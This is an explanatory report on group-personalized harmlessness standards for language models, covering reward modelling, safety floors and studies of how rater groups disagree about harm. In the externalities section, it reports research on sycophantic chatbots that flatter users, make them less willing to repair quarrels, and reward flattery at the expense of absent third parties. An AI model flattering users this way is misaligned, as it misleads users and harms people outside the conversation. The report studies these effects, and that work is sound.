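# Group-personalized harmlessness and the shared safety floor

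## What does it mean for a harmlessness standard to differ between groups?

One goal in training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is harmlessness, which means that a model's replies should not hurt the user or anyone else. Developers have mostly applied one standard of harmlessness to everybody. Under group-personalized harmlessness, the same reply can meet the standard for one group of users and fail it for another, because the groups judge the reply differently. People have suggested approaches like this since at least 2021.

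Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a joke about how stingy a neighboring people is. In his community, people tell such jokes at dinner without giving them much thought. Most of the neighbors, who have heard the same joke from teachers and landlords, find it demeaning. A model with a single standard treats the request the same way whoever makes it, while a model with group standards can tell him the joke but decline to tell it to one of the neighbors.

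### How ratings become a standard

Much of a model's standard comes from ratings. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) described what became the usual procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first paid raters to write good answers to prompts and trained the language model to imitate those answers. Raters then ranked several replies to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply a rater would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

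The reward model's output is a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$. To get from choices to numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the gap between two scores to the probability that a rater picks one reply over the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen. If one scores 1 point higher, it has about a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

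Suppose raters choose between the joke about the neighbors and a polite refusal, and 70% of raters from the user's community choose the joke, against 10% of raters from the neighboring people. If four in five raters come from the user's community, the joke gets 58% of all choices. The reward model then scores it about 0.3 above the refusal, and training pushes the language model toward telling it. With equal numbers of raters from both communities, the joke's share falls to 40% and the refusal scores about 0.4 higher, even though no rater has changed their mind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that a pooled score reflects how the developer sampled and combined the raters, not a neutral human preference. Combining can also lose information. Raters split on a substantial fraction of comparisons in recent datasets, according to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling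 with Anchor Guidance* (2026), and standard methods turn each split into one majority label, so a vote of six to four looks the same as a vote of ten to none.

The raters have often been few. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into bad behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery or using toxic language. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and the team largely let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. Roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. On a sample of comparisons, crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on about 73% of examples. To save money, they had only one contractor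 judge each of most comparisons, so the data couldn't show many of the disagreements.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the raters were careless. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure and in a cultural context, and says that two reasonable raters may disagree.

Harmlessness feedback can also come from sources other than human raters. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human ratings for helpfulness but took harmlessness feedback from an AI model working from written principles. Current practice combines written principles with human feedback. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes training toward the values in a written constitution and paying crowd workers for preference selection and safety evaluation. Written principles move some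 of the choices from raters to the people who write the principles, but the result is still one standard unless they write different principles for different groups.

### Making the score depend on the group

For a group standard, the developer fits a score $r(x, y, g)$ instead of $r(x, y)$, where $g$ is the user group. In the invented case, the shares of 70% and 10% imply that the joke would score about 0.8 above the refusal for the man's community and about 2.2 below it for the neighbors.

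Developers can get such a score in three ways:

- They can train a separate reward model on each group's ratings.
- They can train or prompt one reward model with a group label as part of its input.
- They can build one network with shared inner layers and a separate output, called a head, for each rater or group.

The multi-head design comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labeled as hate speech or not by about three of 18 annotators. They tested how well different designs predicted the majority label. They measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and drops with both missed cases and false alarms.

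| Design | F1 on the majority verdict | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier trained on majority votes | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| A separate classifier per annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Shared network, one head per annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 |

The separate classifiers probably did badly because each one learned only from the posts its own annotator had labeled. In the shared network, every head benefited from all the annotators' labels. The shared network also predicted individual annotators' verdicts better than the separate classifiers, scoring 63.2 against 60.9.

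A second dataset, on emotions in Reddit posts, gave a weaker result. With all 82 annotators, the multi-head network beat the majority-vote classifier on only two of six emotions. After the researchers dropped the 29 annotators who had labeled fewer than 1,000 posts, it did better on four, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. Each head needs enough data, so a small community with few raters would presumably get the least reliable one, which is a problem for a method meant to serve minorities.

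These heads represented individual people, and the system judged existing posts rather than training a chatbot. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues nonetheless suggested that a single global model of this type could adjust its predictions to different value systems. *MOSLIM* (2025) has since put several heads on a reward model for language models, but each head represents a quality such as helpfulness rather than a group of people.

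A group label is the simplest option, since a developer can add it to the prompt of an existing reward model, but it is easy to do badly. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models fit several demographic groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them toward a target group's preferences did not fix these problems on its own. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest that a demographic phrase may trigger an exaggerated association with a group instead of the opinions its members hold. They advise testing such models on questions where groups hardly differ, because a model that produces a false difference there is amplifying a stereotype.

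Whichever design the developer picks, someone has to decide what counts as a group. The letter $g$ may stand for a nationality, a religion, an online community or a cluster of people who rate alike. To get groups large enough for a stable typical answer, *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) dropped some categories and merged others, ending with 13 groups. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out respondents who fit none of the 13. A group can also be a single person. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) write this case as $p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, U_i)$, where the probability of the next word depends on the words so far and on the user, $U_i$. They add that many of the risks and benefits are the same whether a model is fitted to one person or to a small community.

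*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, shows that comparisons determine only the differences between scores, because adding any fixed amount to the scores of all replies to a prompt leaves every predicted choice the same. So when a developer fits each group's scores to that group's comparisons alone, each group has its own arbitrary zero. A rule such as "no group may accept a reply that scores below −2" has no meaning until someone puts the groups' scores on a common scale.

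### Rater, user, target, bystander

In group-personalized harmlessness, $g$ is the group of the user, the person who typed the prompt. Other people also have a stake in the reply. Raters are the people whose judgments were used in training. The targeted group is the people whom a text demeans, threatens or stereotypes, whether or not they read it. A third party is anyone affected by a reply who did not ask for it. Third parties include members of the targeted group when someone else wrote the prompt, and people with no connection to the text's subject, such as a colleague who hears the user repeat a joke from the reply.

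One person can hold several of these roles, even within a day. A woman from the neighboring people might rate chatbot replies for a living. In the evening she asks a chatbot for a joke about her own people, which makes her both a user and a member of the targeted group, and the chatbot applies her group's standard. The next day a colleague reads out a joke about her people that his own chatbot wrote under his group's standard, and she is now a target and a third party.

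Training procedures also mix these roles. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers were both users and raters, since they wrote the prompts and then judged the answers. When Ouyang and colleagues asked whose preferences their model followed, they listed the raters, the researchers who wrote the rating instructions, the customers who sent in prompts, those customers' end users, and the broader population that the model might affect. Their raters could not see the setting in which people would read a given reply. For systems that take images as input, Wu and Bodhwani draw a related distinction between the people in a picture and the people whose judgments set the target.

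### A floor, and thresholds above it

Proposals for personalization usually include limits. Kirk and colleagues, for example, would let users choose reading level and style but forbid anyone to adapt a model toward child abuse material or incitement to genocide. A shared safety floor is a set of such protections that apply to every user and that no group's standard may lower. Adjustable thresholds are limits above the floor that may differ between user groups, such as those on swearing or rudeness.

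Image generators can already apply different thresholds to the same request from different users. The method in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) suppresses content for users whose profiles require it but keeps it available to users with permissive profiles.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) puts a related arrangement into mathematics. Each user $z$ has a personal reward, $r_{\text{user}}$. All users share a cost function $c$, which measures how unsafe an action is, and each has a tolerance $\zeta_z$ for total cost. The best behavior $\pi$ for user $z$ earns as much personal reward as possible within that tolerance:

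$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_{\text{user}}(s_t, a_t, z)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le \zeta_z$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. The only limit all users agree on is that of the most permissive user, $\max_z \zeta_z$. If three users have tolerances of 2, 5 and 9, they all rule out only a total cost above 9. If developers based the floor on users' agreement, it would therefore drop whenever a user joined who was more tolerant than all the current ones. A shared safety floor, as defined above, cannot depend on its users in this way, so it has to have another basis.

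The formula also assumes that people measure cost the same way and differ only in how much they will tolerate. The joke does not fit that assumption well, because the two communities disagree about how bad it is.

Many people decide what belongs in the floor by distinguishing harm from offense. A reply offends people if it disgusts, insults or upsets them, and harms them if it sets back their interests or rights, for example by helping a stalker find an address. Under this distinction, protections against harm belong in the floor, and limits on offense can differ between groups. People dispute both the distinction and where to draw it, and training data often don't separate the two. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes an instruction for an AI judge to consider whether a reply is offensive or discriminatory, whether it aids a dangerous or illegal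 act, and whether it gives sensitive advice carelessly. The judge then returns a single yes or no, so a "yes" alone doesn't show whether the reply was an insult or help with a crime. Ouyang and colleagues count psychological and social harm alongside physical harm, which includes much that others would call offense.

Some cases are easy to classify. *SafeCRS* (2026), a paper on systems that recommend products and films, objects that existing methods define safety for the whole population and so overlook users for whom horror films or non-halal food are unsuitable because of their age, culture or history of trauma. A stricter setting protects such a user and affects hardly anyone else. The joke is harder to classify. The neighbors certainly take offense at it, but the two communities might well disagree about whether it also sets back the neighbors' interests, say by making a landlord slightly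 warier of renting to them.

### Why people want group standards, and why others fear them

Supporters of group-specific standards object to where the single standard comes from. Kirk and colleagues use the phrase "tyranny of the crowdworker" for reliance on feedback from typically fewer than 100 people, who follow guidelines from a few developers and researchers. Majority voting then overrides minorities among the raters. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues argue that people with first-hand experience of a subject are scarce on crowdwork platforms, so they are outvoted. Developers also have misgivings about setting norms for everybody. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for its models, warns against training models to decide which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then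 be adjudicating morality very broadly. Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to match everyone's preferences at once, and suggested that one path forward was to condition models on the preferences of particular groups, for use by people who endorse those values.

They added that such models might still affect the rest of society, which is what the critics fear. Kirk and colleagues, who also see real benefits in personalization, warn that users could make themselves a racist or extremist model, or have a model write misogynistic comments for them to post online. The people those comments target did not choose the model's standard. The usual test may not reveal a problem either, because researchers grade a group-conditioned model on how well it matches the opinions of its target group. As *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* points out, that grade does not measure what else the conditioning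 changed.

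## How far do groups differ in what they judge harmful?

Groups differ on average in what they judge harmful, but members of the same group usually differ from one another by much more than the group averages do. This is a problem for a group standard, which treats every member of a group alike.

### What 100 people made of 150 prompts

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, assuming an AI assistant would answer each one helpfully and accurately. The scale ran from 0 (a question about today's weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about how to traffic children across borders). To find borderline cases, the study used a language model to rewrite each of 5,692 seed prompts at 11 levels of harm, then selected 150, mostly from the middle levels.

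They then estimated how much of the variance in the ratings they could explain from the prompts' content and the raters' traits. These included demographic traits, such as age and education, and psychological traits, such as empathy and moral values.

| Used to explain the ratings | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Prompt features | 27.3% |
| Rater traits | 2.3% |
| Rater traits and interactions between them | 6.9% |
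| Prompt features and rater traits | 30.7% |

An interaction means that the effect of one trait depends on another. Political differences, for example, were larger among people who had experienced more toxicity online.

The 2.3% is low partly because of the study's design, as Li and colleagues point out. Much of the variance comes from some prompts being worse than others, and raters' traits can't explain any of that part because the same 100 people rated every prompt. The team's best model based on prompt text alone explained 39% of the variance. If that is about all that the prompts account for, the other 61% is disagreement over the same prompt, plus noise. By this rough estimate, traits explain about 4% of that remainder, and traits with their interactions about 11%, which still leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

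The figures may also be too high. The study has 15,000 ratings but only 100 raters, and the model with interactions describes those raters with 24 predictors, some of which will fit by chance. The trait models also had no separate term for how strict each rater was in general, so a few very strict people who happen to share a trait can make the trait look important. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, included such a term when they reanalyzed several datasets of hateful or offensive language. In two of them, no rater trait had a clear effect of its own. An earlier analysis of one of these two had found demographic effects, and Maurer and colleagues suspect that the added term explains the difference. Some traits still mattered in combination with wording. In that same dataset, older raters' ratings depended more on whether a text contained hateful words.

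In Li and colleagues' study, people who used social media more or had met more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not predict ratings on their own. Ratings were higher for content involving harm to children, self-harm or crime, and relatively low for psychological and social harm, which is how most people would classify the joke about the neighbors. Some traits also changed how much a type of content affected ratings. For example, straight raters gave discrimination slightly less weight than other raters did. The largest of these effects was under 0.04 standard deviations.

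Li and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict an individual's ratings. They gave GPT-4.1, a language model, ratings of 100 prompts as examples and asked it to predict the person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 25 points out of 100 when the examples were everyone's average ratings, and by about 20 when they were the person's own. Some of that improvement may come from learning how the person uses the scale, since some people rate everything high. The study did not test a version fitted to a demographic group, so the improvement supports fitting models to individuals but provides little evidence about groups.

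### Agreement within groups and between them

Most labeling projects use three to five raters per item, which is too few to compare groups. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *DICES Dataset*, and later studies of group differences have relied heavily on their data. In one part of DICES, 123 US raters judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe. The team removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 rated conversations safe 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were otherwise unsure. A second part has 990 conversations and raters from both India and the United States.

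Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, used the 350 conversations to ask whether people agree more with their own group than with everyone else. They measured agreement within a group with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between pairs of raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if they answered at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A matching measure gives the agreement between raters inside the group and raters outside it. The group association index is the group's alpha divided by this measure, and it is above 1 when members agree more with one another than with outsiders.

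| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| All Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| All Black raters | 23 | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.06 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men had the highest index in the table, but their agreement with one another was only 0.218, much closer to chance than to consensus. White women and Asian women each agreed more with outsiders than with members of their own group. A chatbot standard for Asian women based on these data would come from nine people who hardly agreed with one another. Treating White raters as a single group would also have been misleading, because the men agreed more with one another than with outsiders, while the women did the opposite.

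Alpha may exaggerate disagreement. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that it is low when one answer is much more common than the other, and that their other measures showed much higher agreement. But simple percentages lead to a similar conclusion about groups. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, compared pairs of raters in DICES and two other datasets. Two raters gave the same verdict on an item 63–71% of the time, and belonging to the same demographic group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

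Differences between world regions seem larger. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analyzed social media posts that 4,309 people from 21 countries had rated for offensiveness. North Americans had an index of 1.31 and sub-Saharan Africans 1.36, both higher than any value in the table. Agreement within these two regions was still only about 0.14.

### Images

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of AI-generated images. In it, 637 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, judged 1,000 images with the prompts that produced them. The researchers favored images on which earlier raters had disagreed, so their figures, like those of Li and colleagues, probably overstate how often people disagree about ordinary requests.

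Women tended to rate images as more harmful than men did, and Black raters more than White raters. A randomly chosen woman has a 0.55 chance of giving a higher score than a randomly chosen man, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The chance is 0.57 for a Black and a White rater, and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest age groups. Overall agreement was 0.24.

These small tendencies can still change whether an image gets flagged. Safety teams often average a handful of ratings and apply a cutoff, so the researchers simulated panels of five raters. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of only South Asian, only Latinx or only Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (roughly one in 18) that panels drawn from all other raters would probably have passed.

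The researchers also asked people how harmful they found the image and, separately, how harmful others would find it. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), the first version of the study, has the average scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
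| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |

The gap between Black and White raters was 0.43 points on the first question and 0.20 on the second. People apparently have some idea that others react differently, and the groups' ratings are closer when the question asks about those reactions.

### Language models as stand-ins for raters

Human ratings are expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to answer as a member of a group would. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026), Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues asked three models to rate how unsafe prompts were on a scale from 0 to 1. Each prompt came with a demographic description, such as a college-educated Asian woman aged 18 to 25 living in a city. The descriptions had little effect on the ratings, and average scores for the subgroups stayed within 0.06 of the overall average.

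No member of any group took part, so the results don't show that the groups themselves barely differ. The models may have made little use of the description. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It gives GPT-4o's sensitivity to demographics as 0.119 in one place and 0.092 in another, but its formula, applied to the averages it reports, produces a value below 0.01.

Other work suggests that models' ratings understate how much people disagree. In *StereoTales* (2026), people and models rated how harmful stereotypes were. For a typical stereotype, the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.00 among people and 0.61 among models. When Rastogi and colleagues gave a small Google model group labels, the correlation between its ratings and human ratings rose from about 0.02 to 0.23. The gain was similar for every group, so some of it may not depend on which group the label named.

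### How well a group label describes its members

Social scientists call it the ecological fallacy to assume that a given member of a group shares the group's average view. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) tested whether knowing raters' demographic groups helps predict their individual judgments. It added layers for those groups to a model that already predicted individual raters' verdicts on toxic comments, and the predictions did not improve significantly.

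Wang and colleagues explain why results like this don't settle the matter. They split a rater's verdict $y$ on a text $x$ into three parts:

$$y = c(x) + \delta(x, z) + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $c$, is how people in general see the text. The second, $\delta$, is the shift associated with the rater's demographic profile $z$. The third, $\varepsilon$, is everything else about the individual, with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging $n$ raters from one group reduces the variance of the individual part to $\sigma^2/n$ but leaves the group's shift unchanged. The shift can therefore be very hard to detect in any one person's ratings but clear in group averages. When Wang and colleagues gave language models the raters' demographics, accuracy on individuals rose only from 58.7% to 58.9%, but the squared error on group averages fell from 0.263 to 0.230.

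A group standard is built from averages, so the case for it depends on how many members the average misrepresents. Across their three datasets, Wang and colleagues found that no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in verdicts on the same item, and in DICES none explained more than 1.7%. Even a trait that explains about 6% can matter. If 62.5% of one group and 37.5% of another, equally large group find a reply offensive, group membership explains 6.25% of the variation, but the two majorities disagree. A single standard then gives half of all users a verdict they disagree with, while separate standards reduce this to 37.5%. If group membership explains only 1.7%, the same calculation shows that separate standards reduce it to about 43.5%.

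So group standards could serve people somewhat better than a single standard, but they would still be wrong for about four in ten people on divisive items. These percentages are averages over many texts, and some texts will divide groups more sharply. In the invented case of the joke, which 70% of one community and 10% of the other preferred to a refusal, membership would explain 37.5% of the variation. Group standards make the most sense for cases like that, if developers can find them.

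Disagreement within groups can be addressed by using narrower groups. Among the image raters, young Black people had an index of 1.39, well above the 1.12 for Black raters overall. Nationality is also a crude category. *DVMap* (2026), which analyzed the World Values Survey, found that religion, income or occupation predicted answers on some subjects much better than country did. But every division leaves fewer people in each group, and nine White men, for example, are a small basis for a standard. Wu and Bodhwani, who also point out that groups shrink, recommend that researchers report the size of each group and show that the finer estimates improve on the coarse ones, or else use statistical methods that draw on data from larger groups to make estimates for small ones.

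Another response is to allow for several opinions within a group. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) had a model generate several perspectives for each demographic group instead of one, which improved its predictions of survey answers. This works for predicting a spread of opinion, but a chatbot deciding whether to tell a joke still needs a single answer.

If the developer ignores the spread within a group, the group label becomes a stereotype. A model may show a woman a slur she finds vile because most people with her profile don't mind it. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) argues that when language models adapt to a culture, they capture less of what distinguishes the people in it. Li and colleagues warn that findings about traits, including their own, could be misused to profile people.

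Developers could avoid much of this by grouping users who give similar ratings, whatever their background, since members of each group would then agree by construction. But the developer would need ratings from each user to assign them to a group, and with enough ratings it could fit the model to the user directly, as Li and colleagues did.

### Predicting a judgment and adopting it

Even a perfect prediction of what a group accepts would not settle whether to adopt the group's judgment. White men in DICES called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe. A reward model that learned this pattern would predict their ratings well, but its accuracy would not be evidence that the conversations were safe.

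I think people's judgments are the only basis for one kind of harm rating, but not for another. Someone might object that they are the only basis for both, because no instrument measures harm and every standard comes from somebody's judgment.

 

People are the best authority on whether a text upsets them, so for replies that affect only the user, a developer needs little more than a good prediction of the user's reaction. But people can be wrong when they say that a text won't hurt anyone else.

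In the image study, White raters put the harm to themselves at 0.77 on average and the harm to others at 1.15, while Black raters put the harm to themselves at 1.20. A model trained only on how White raters felt would miss much of the harm that Black raters reported, and even the harm that White raters expected others to feel. Outsiders can also overestimate harm. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), people outside the targeted group rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asians did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

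Replacing the crowd with experts doesn't settle what counts as harmful, because the two groups disagree and the results don't show which is right. In DICES, trust and safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of conversations, and the experts were nearly always stricter. With images, experts were often more lenient, passing many that the diverse raters found harmful, especially for bias.

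These studies also don't show what happens to other people when a developer trains a model on one group's ratings. Finding that out takes an experiment like the one by Ali and colleagues with US and German participants, covered in the next section. Prabhakaran and colleagues' method can establish that two groups disagree systematically, but they say more work is needed to separate disagreement worth preserving from disagreement caused by, for example, poorly trained raters.

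## Can a standard fitted to one group leave other people less protected?

It can in principle, and in one experiment where many of the prompts were about women, models trained on men's ratings wrote slightly more toxic replies than models trained on women's ratings. But the argument for this risk depends on conditions that often don't hold, and shared standards have also left some of the same people unprotected.

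### The cost that ratings leave out

Economists call harm to people outside a deal an externality. The usual example is factory smoke that reaches neighbors who neither make nor buy the goods. The case against group standards rests on the same idea. A group's ratings mostly reflect how a chatbot's replies affect its own members. A text about other people can hurt them, and they didn't rate it. A reward fitted to the group's ratings therefore leaves out that harm, and training pushes the model toward texts that cause it.

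Stated like this, the argument assumes that raters are selfish. A rough formula for the score that rater $i$ gives a reply allows for some concern about others:

$$s_i = b_i - \lambda_i \hat{h}_i$$

Here $b_i$ is what the reply is worth to the rater personally (negative if it upsets them), $\hat{h}_i$ is the harm they expect it to do to other people, and $\lambda_i$ is how much they care about that harm, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as about harm to themselves). The image raters in the previous section expected more harm to others than to themselves, so the last term can be large. But a group's average score counts the harm to outsiders in full only if members estimate it correctly and care about it fully.

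If the targeted people are among the raters, their hurt is already part of $b_i$, so nobody has to guess at it. A standard fitted to another group leaves out their ratings, and the effect depends on what share of the raters they were. In the invented case of the joke about the neighbors, the joke got 40% of choices when both communities supplied equal numbers of raters, and it gets 70% with the man's community alone. If the neighbors had been only 2% of the raters, leaving them out would raise the joke's share from 69% to 70%. Pooled ratings give a small minority little protection, so the minority loses little under a group standard. The worry is more serious for women, who make up about half of many rater pools.

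*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers a formal measure of how one person's training data affects someone else. It compares the model trained on everybody with a model trained without person $n$, and calculates the change in person $m$'s welfare:

$$\text{change for } m = \sum_k w_{m,k}\,\big(e_k - e'_k\big)$$

Here $e_k$ is the size of effect $k$ under the model trained on everybody, $e'_k$ is its size under the model trained without $n$, and $w_{m,k}$ is how much $m$ values that effect. Suppose including the man's ratings raises entertainment by 0.5 and lowers respect for the neighbors by 0.4. A neighbor who gives entertainment a weight of 0.2 and respect a weight of 1 loses 0.3, while the man, if his weights are 1 and 0.1, gains 0.46. To calculate her loss, a developer needs the neighbor's weights, which the ratings of the man's community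 don't contain.

Studies of flattery provide the clearest evidence that users' ratings can miss harm to other people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Some used a chatbot that took their side about as often as leading commercial models do, and others used one that did not flatter them. The flattered participants rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, reported that participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. Those replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A developer who trained on the quality ratings would reward flattery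 to the detriment of the other person in the quarrel, who never saw the conversation.

Some disadvantages to others are acceptable. A chatbot that helps a tenant write a complaint disadvantages the landlord, but few people would want it to refuse. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) therefore calls an assistant misaligned if it *disproportionately* favors the user at the expense of society, which includes people who don't use it.

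Even when ratings leave out a serious harm, a group standard makes outsiders worse off only if the group is lenient about texts that target them, those texts reach them or change how users treat them, and no other safeguard prevents this.

### Leniency toward particular people

If a group tolerates more of everything, its standard would expose everyone to somewhat harsher text. The worry is greater if a group is lenient about some targets and strict about other things.

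In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found that pattern in the United States. They asked people how offensive and how racist they considered social media posts, and measured their attitudes, including racist beliefs, meaning the denial of racial inequality or resentment toward racial minorities. In the first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts: five that were racist toward Black people, five in African American English and five with swearing.

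People who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). They rated the posts in African American English as very slightly more racist (0.09), so they were not more lenient in general. Political conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did (−0.37) but the swearing more offensive (0.17). A standard fitted to conservatives would therefore be laxer about anti-Black text and stricter about swearing than one fitted to liberals, and a developer couldn't reproduce it by adjusting a single tolerance setting.

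The second study was closer to ordinary labeling work, with 173 people, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Participants with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist, but the coefficients were only −0.13 and −0.19, respectively. These aren't directly comparable to the first study's correlations because they come from a different statistical model and participants answered just one question per attitude. Still, the first study's correlations are probably a poor guide to how strong the effect would be in a typical dataset.

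In the first study, attitudes were more strongly related to ratings than race was. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and White participants 3.59, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations. The correlation of −0.51 implies that a person whose racist beliefs are one standard deviation above average would rate the posts about one standard deviation less offensive than a person whose beliefs are one standard deviation below average. So the effect of a group standard depends heavily on how the groups are chosen. A standard for all White users would average over very different attitudes, but one for an online community formed around hostility to Black people, or for a cluster of users who rate alike, would not. Grouping people by their ratings solves the problem of disagreement within groups, but it also puts people who are lenient about the same targets together.

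Later research partly supports this. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, had 43 crowdworkers in the UK label 1,600 online texts. Compared with moderate scorers, people who scored high on approval of social hierarchy had about a fifth of the odds of calling a text sexist, as did people who scored high on hostility to feminist demands. But people with high authoritarianism scores called more texts sexist, so prejudice and leniency don't always go together. The crowdworkers also agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict, and 43 people is a small sample for drawing conclusions about attitudes.

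*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, used 135,556 labels from 8,472 people to examine both who rated a text and whom it targeted. For each group of raters and each target, it compared the group's labels with everyone else's on the same posts. The labels differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 combinations, though the threshold for significance was loose ($p < 0.1$). Young adults and teenagers tended to report less hate across targets, which looks like general leniency. Other differences depended on the target. For example, transgender women were especially likely to see hate in posts about gay, lesbian and bisexual people.

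Raters from 16 of 29 groups labeled posts targeting their own group significantly differently than outsiders did. Ten of these groups saw more hate than outsiders, and six saw less. Outsiders are therefore not reliably more lenient, and a standard fitted to them may sometimes protect a group more than one fitted to its own members would.

The figure of 900 is probably too high, because the statistical test treats all the labels as independent even though each person supplied about 17 of them. This collection is also one of the two in which Maurer and colleagues found no clear effect of any single trait. Age and ideology did matter in combination. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

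Developers can't check for targeted leniency by asking language models to play the raters. Giorgi and colleagues gave a model the demographic traits of each human rater, and significant differences appeared in only 65 of the 1,950 combinations. The direction and strength of those differences had almost no relation to the pattern among human raters. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) reports that models playing conservatives rated some blatantly racist posts as less toxic than models playing Black people did, but it selected the three posts with the largest gaps.

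### From the chat to other people

If the man reads the joke alone and forgets it, the neighbors lose nothing, unless demeaning people behind their backs harms them in itself. They can lose something if he posts the joke, repeats it at work or remembers it when one of them asks to rent his flat. The condition is easiest to meet when people use a chatbot to write things for others to read, such as comments, advertisements or speeches.

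Changes in behavior are harder to establish. Cheng and colleagues showed that one conversation can change how people intend to treat someone else. In another of their experiments, telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human made no significant difference, so labeling replies probably wouldn't help. But they measured intentions rather than actions, and they studied quarrels between individuals. A landlord who laughs at a joke, for example, may still treat applicants as he did before.

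Small effects could still add up. Kirk and colleagues argue that personalization's effects on individuals become social effects as they accumulate. They cite research on social media in which people who mostly saw opinions like their own overestimated how popular those opinions were. A chatbot that tells the joke without hesitation might lead the man to make a similar mistake, though this is a guess by analogy.

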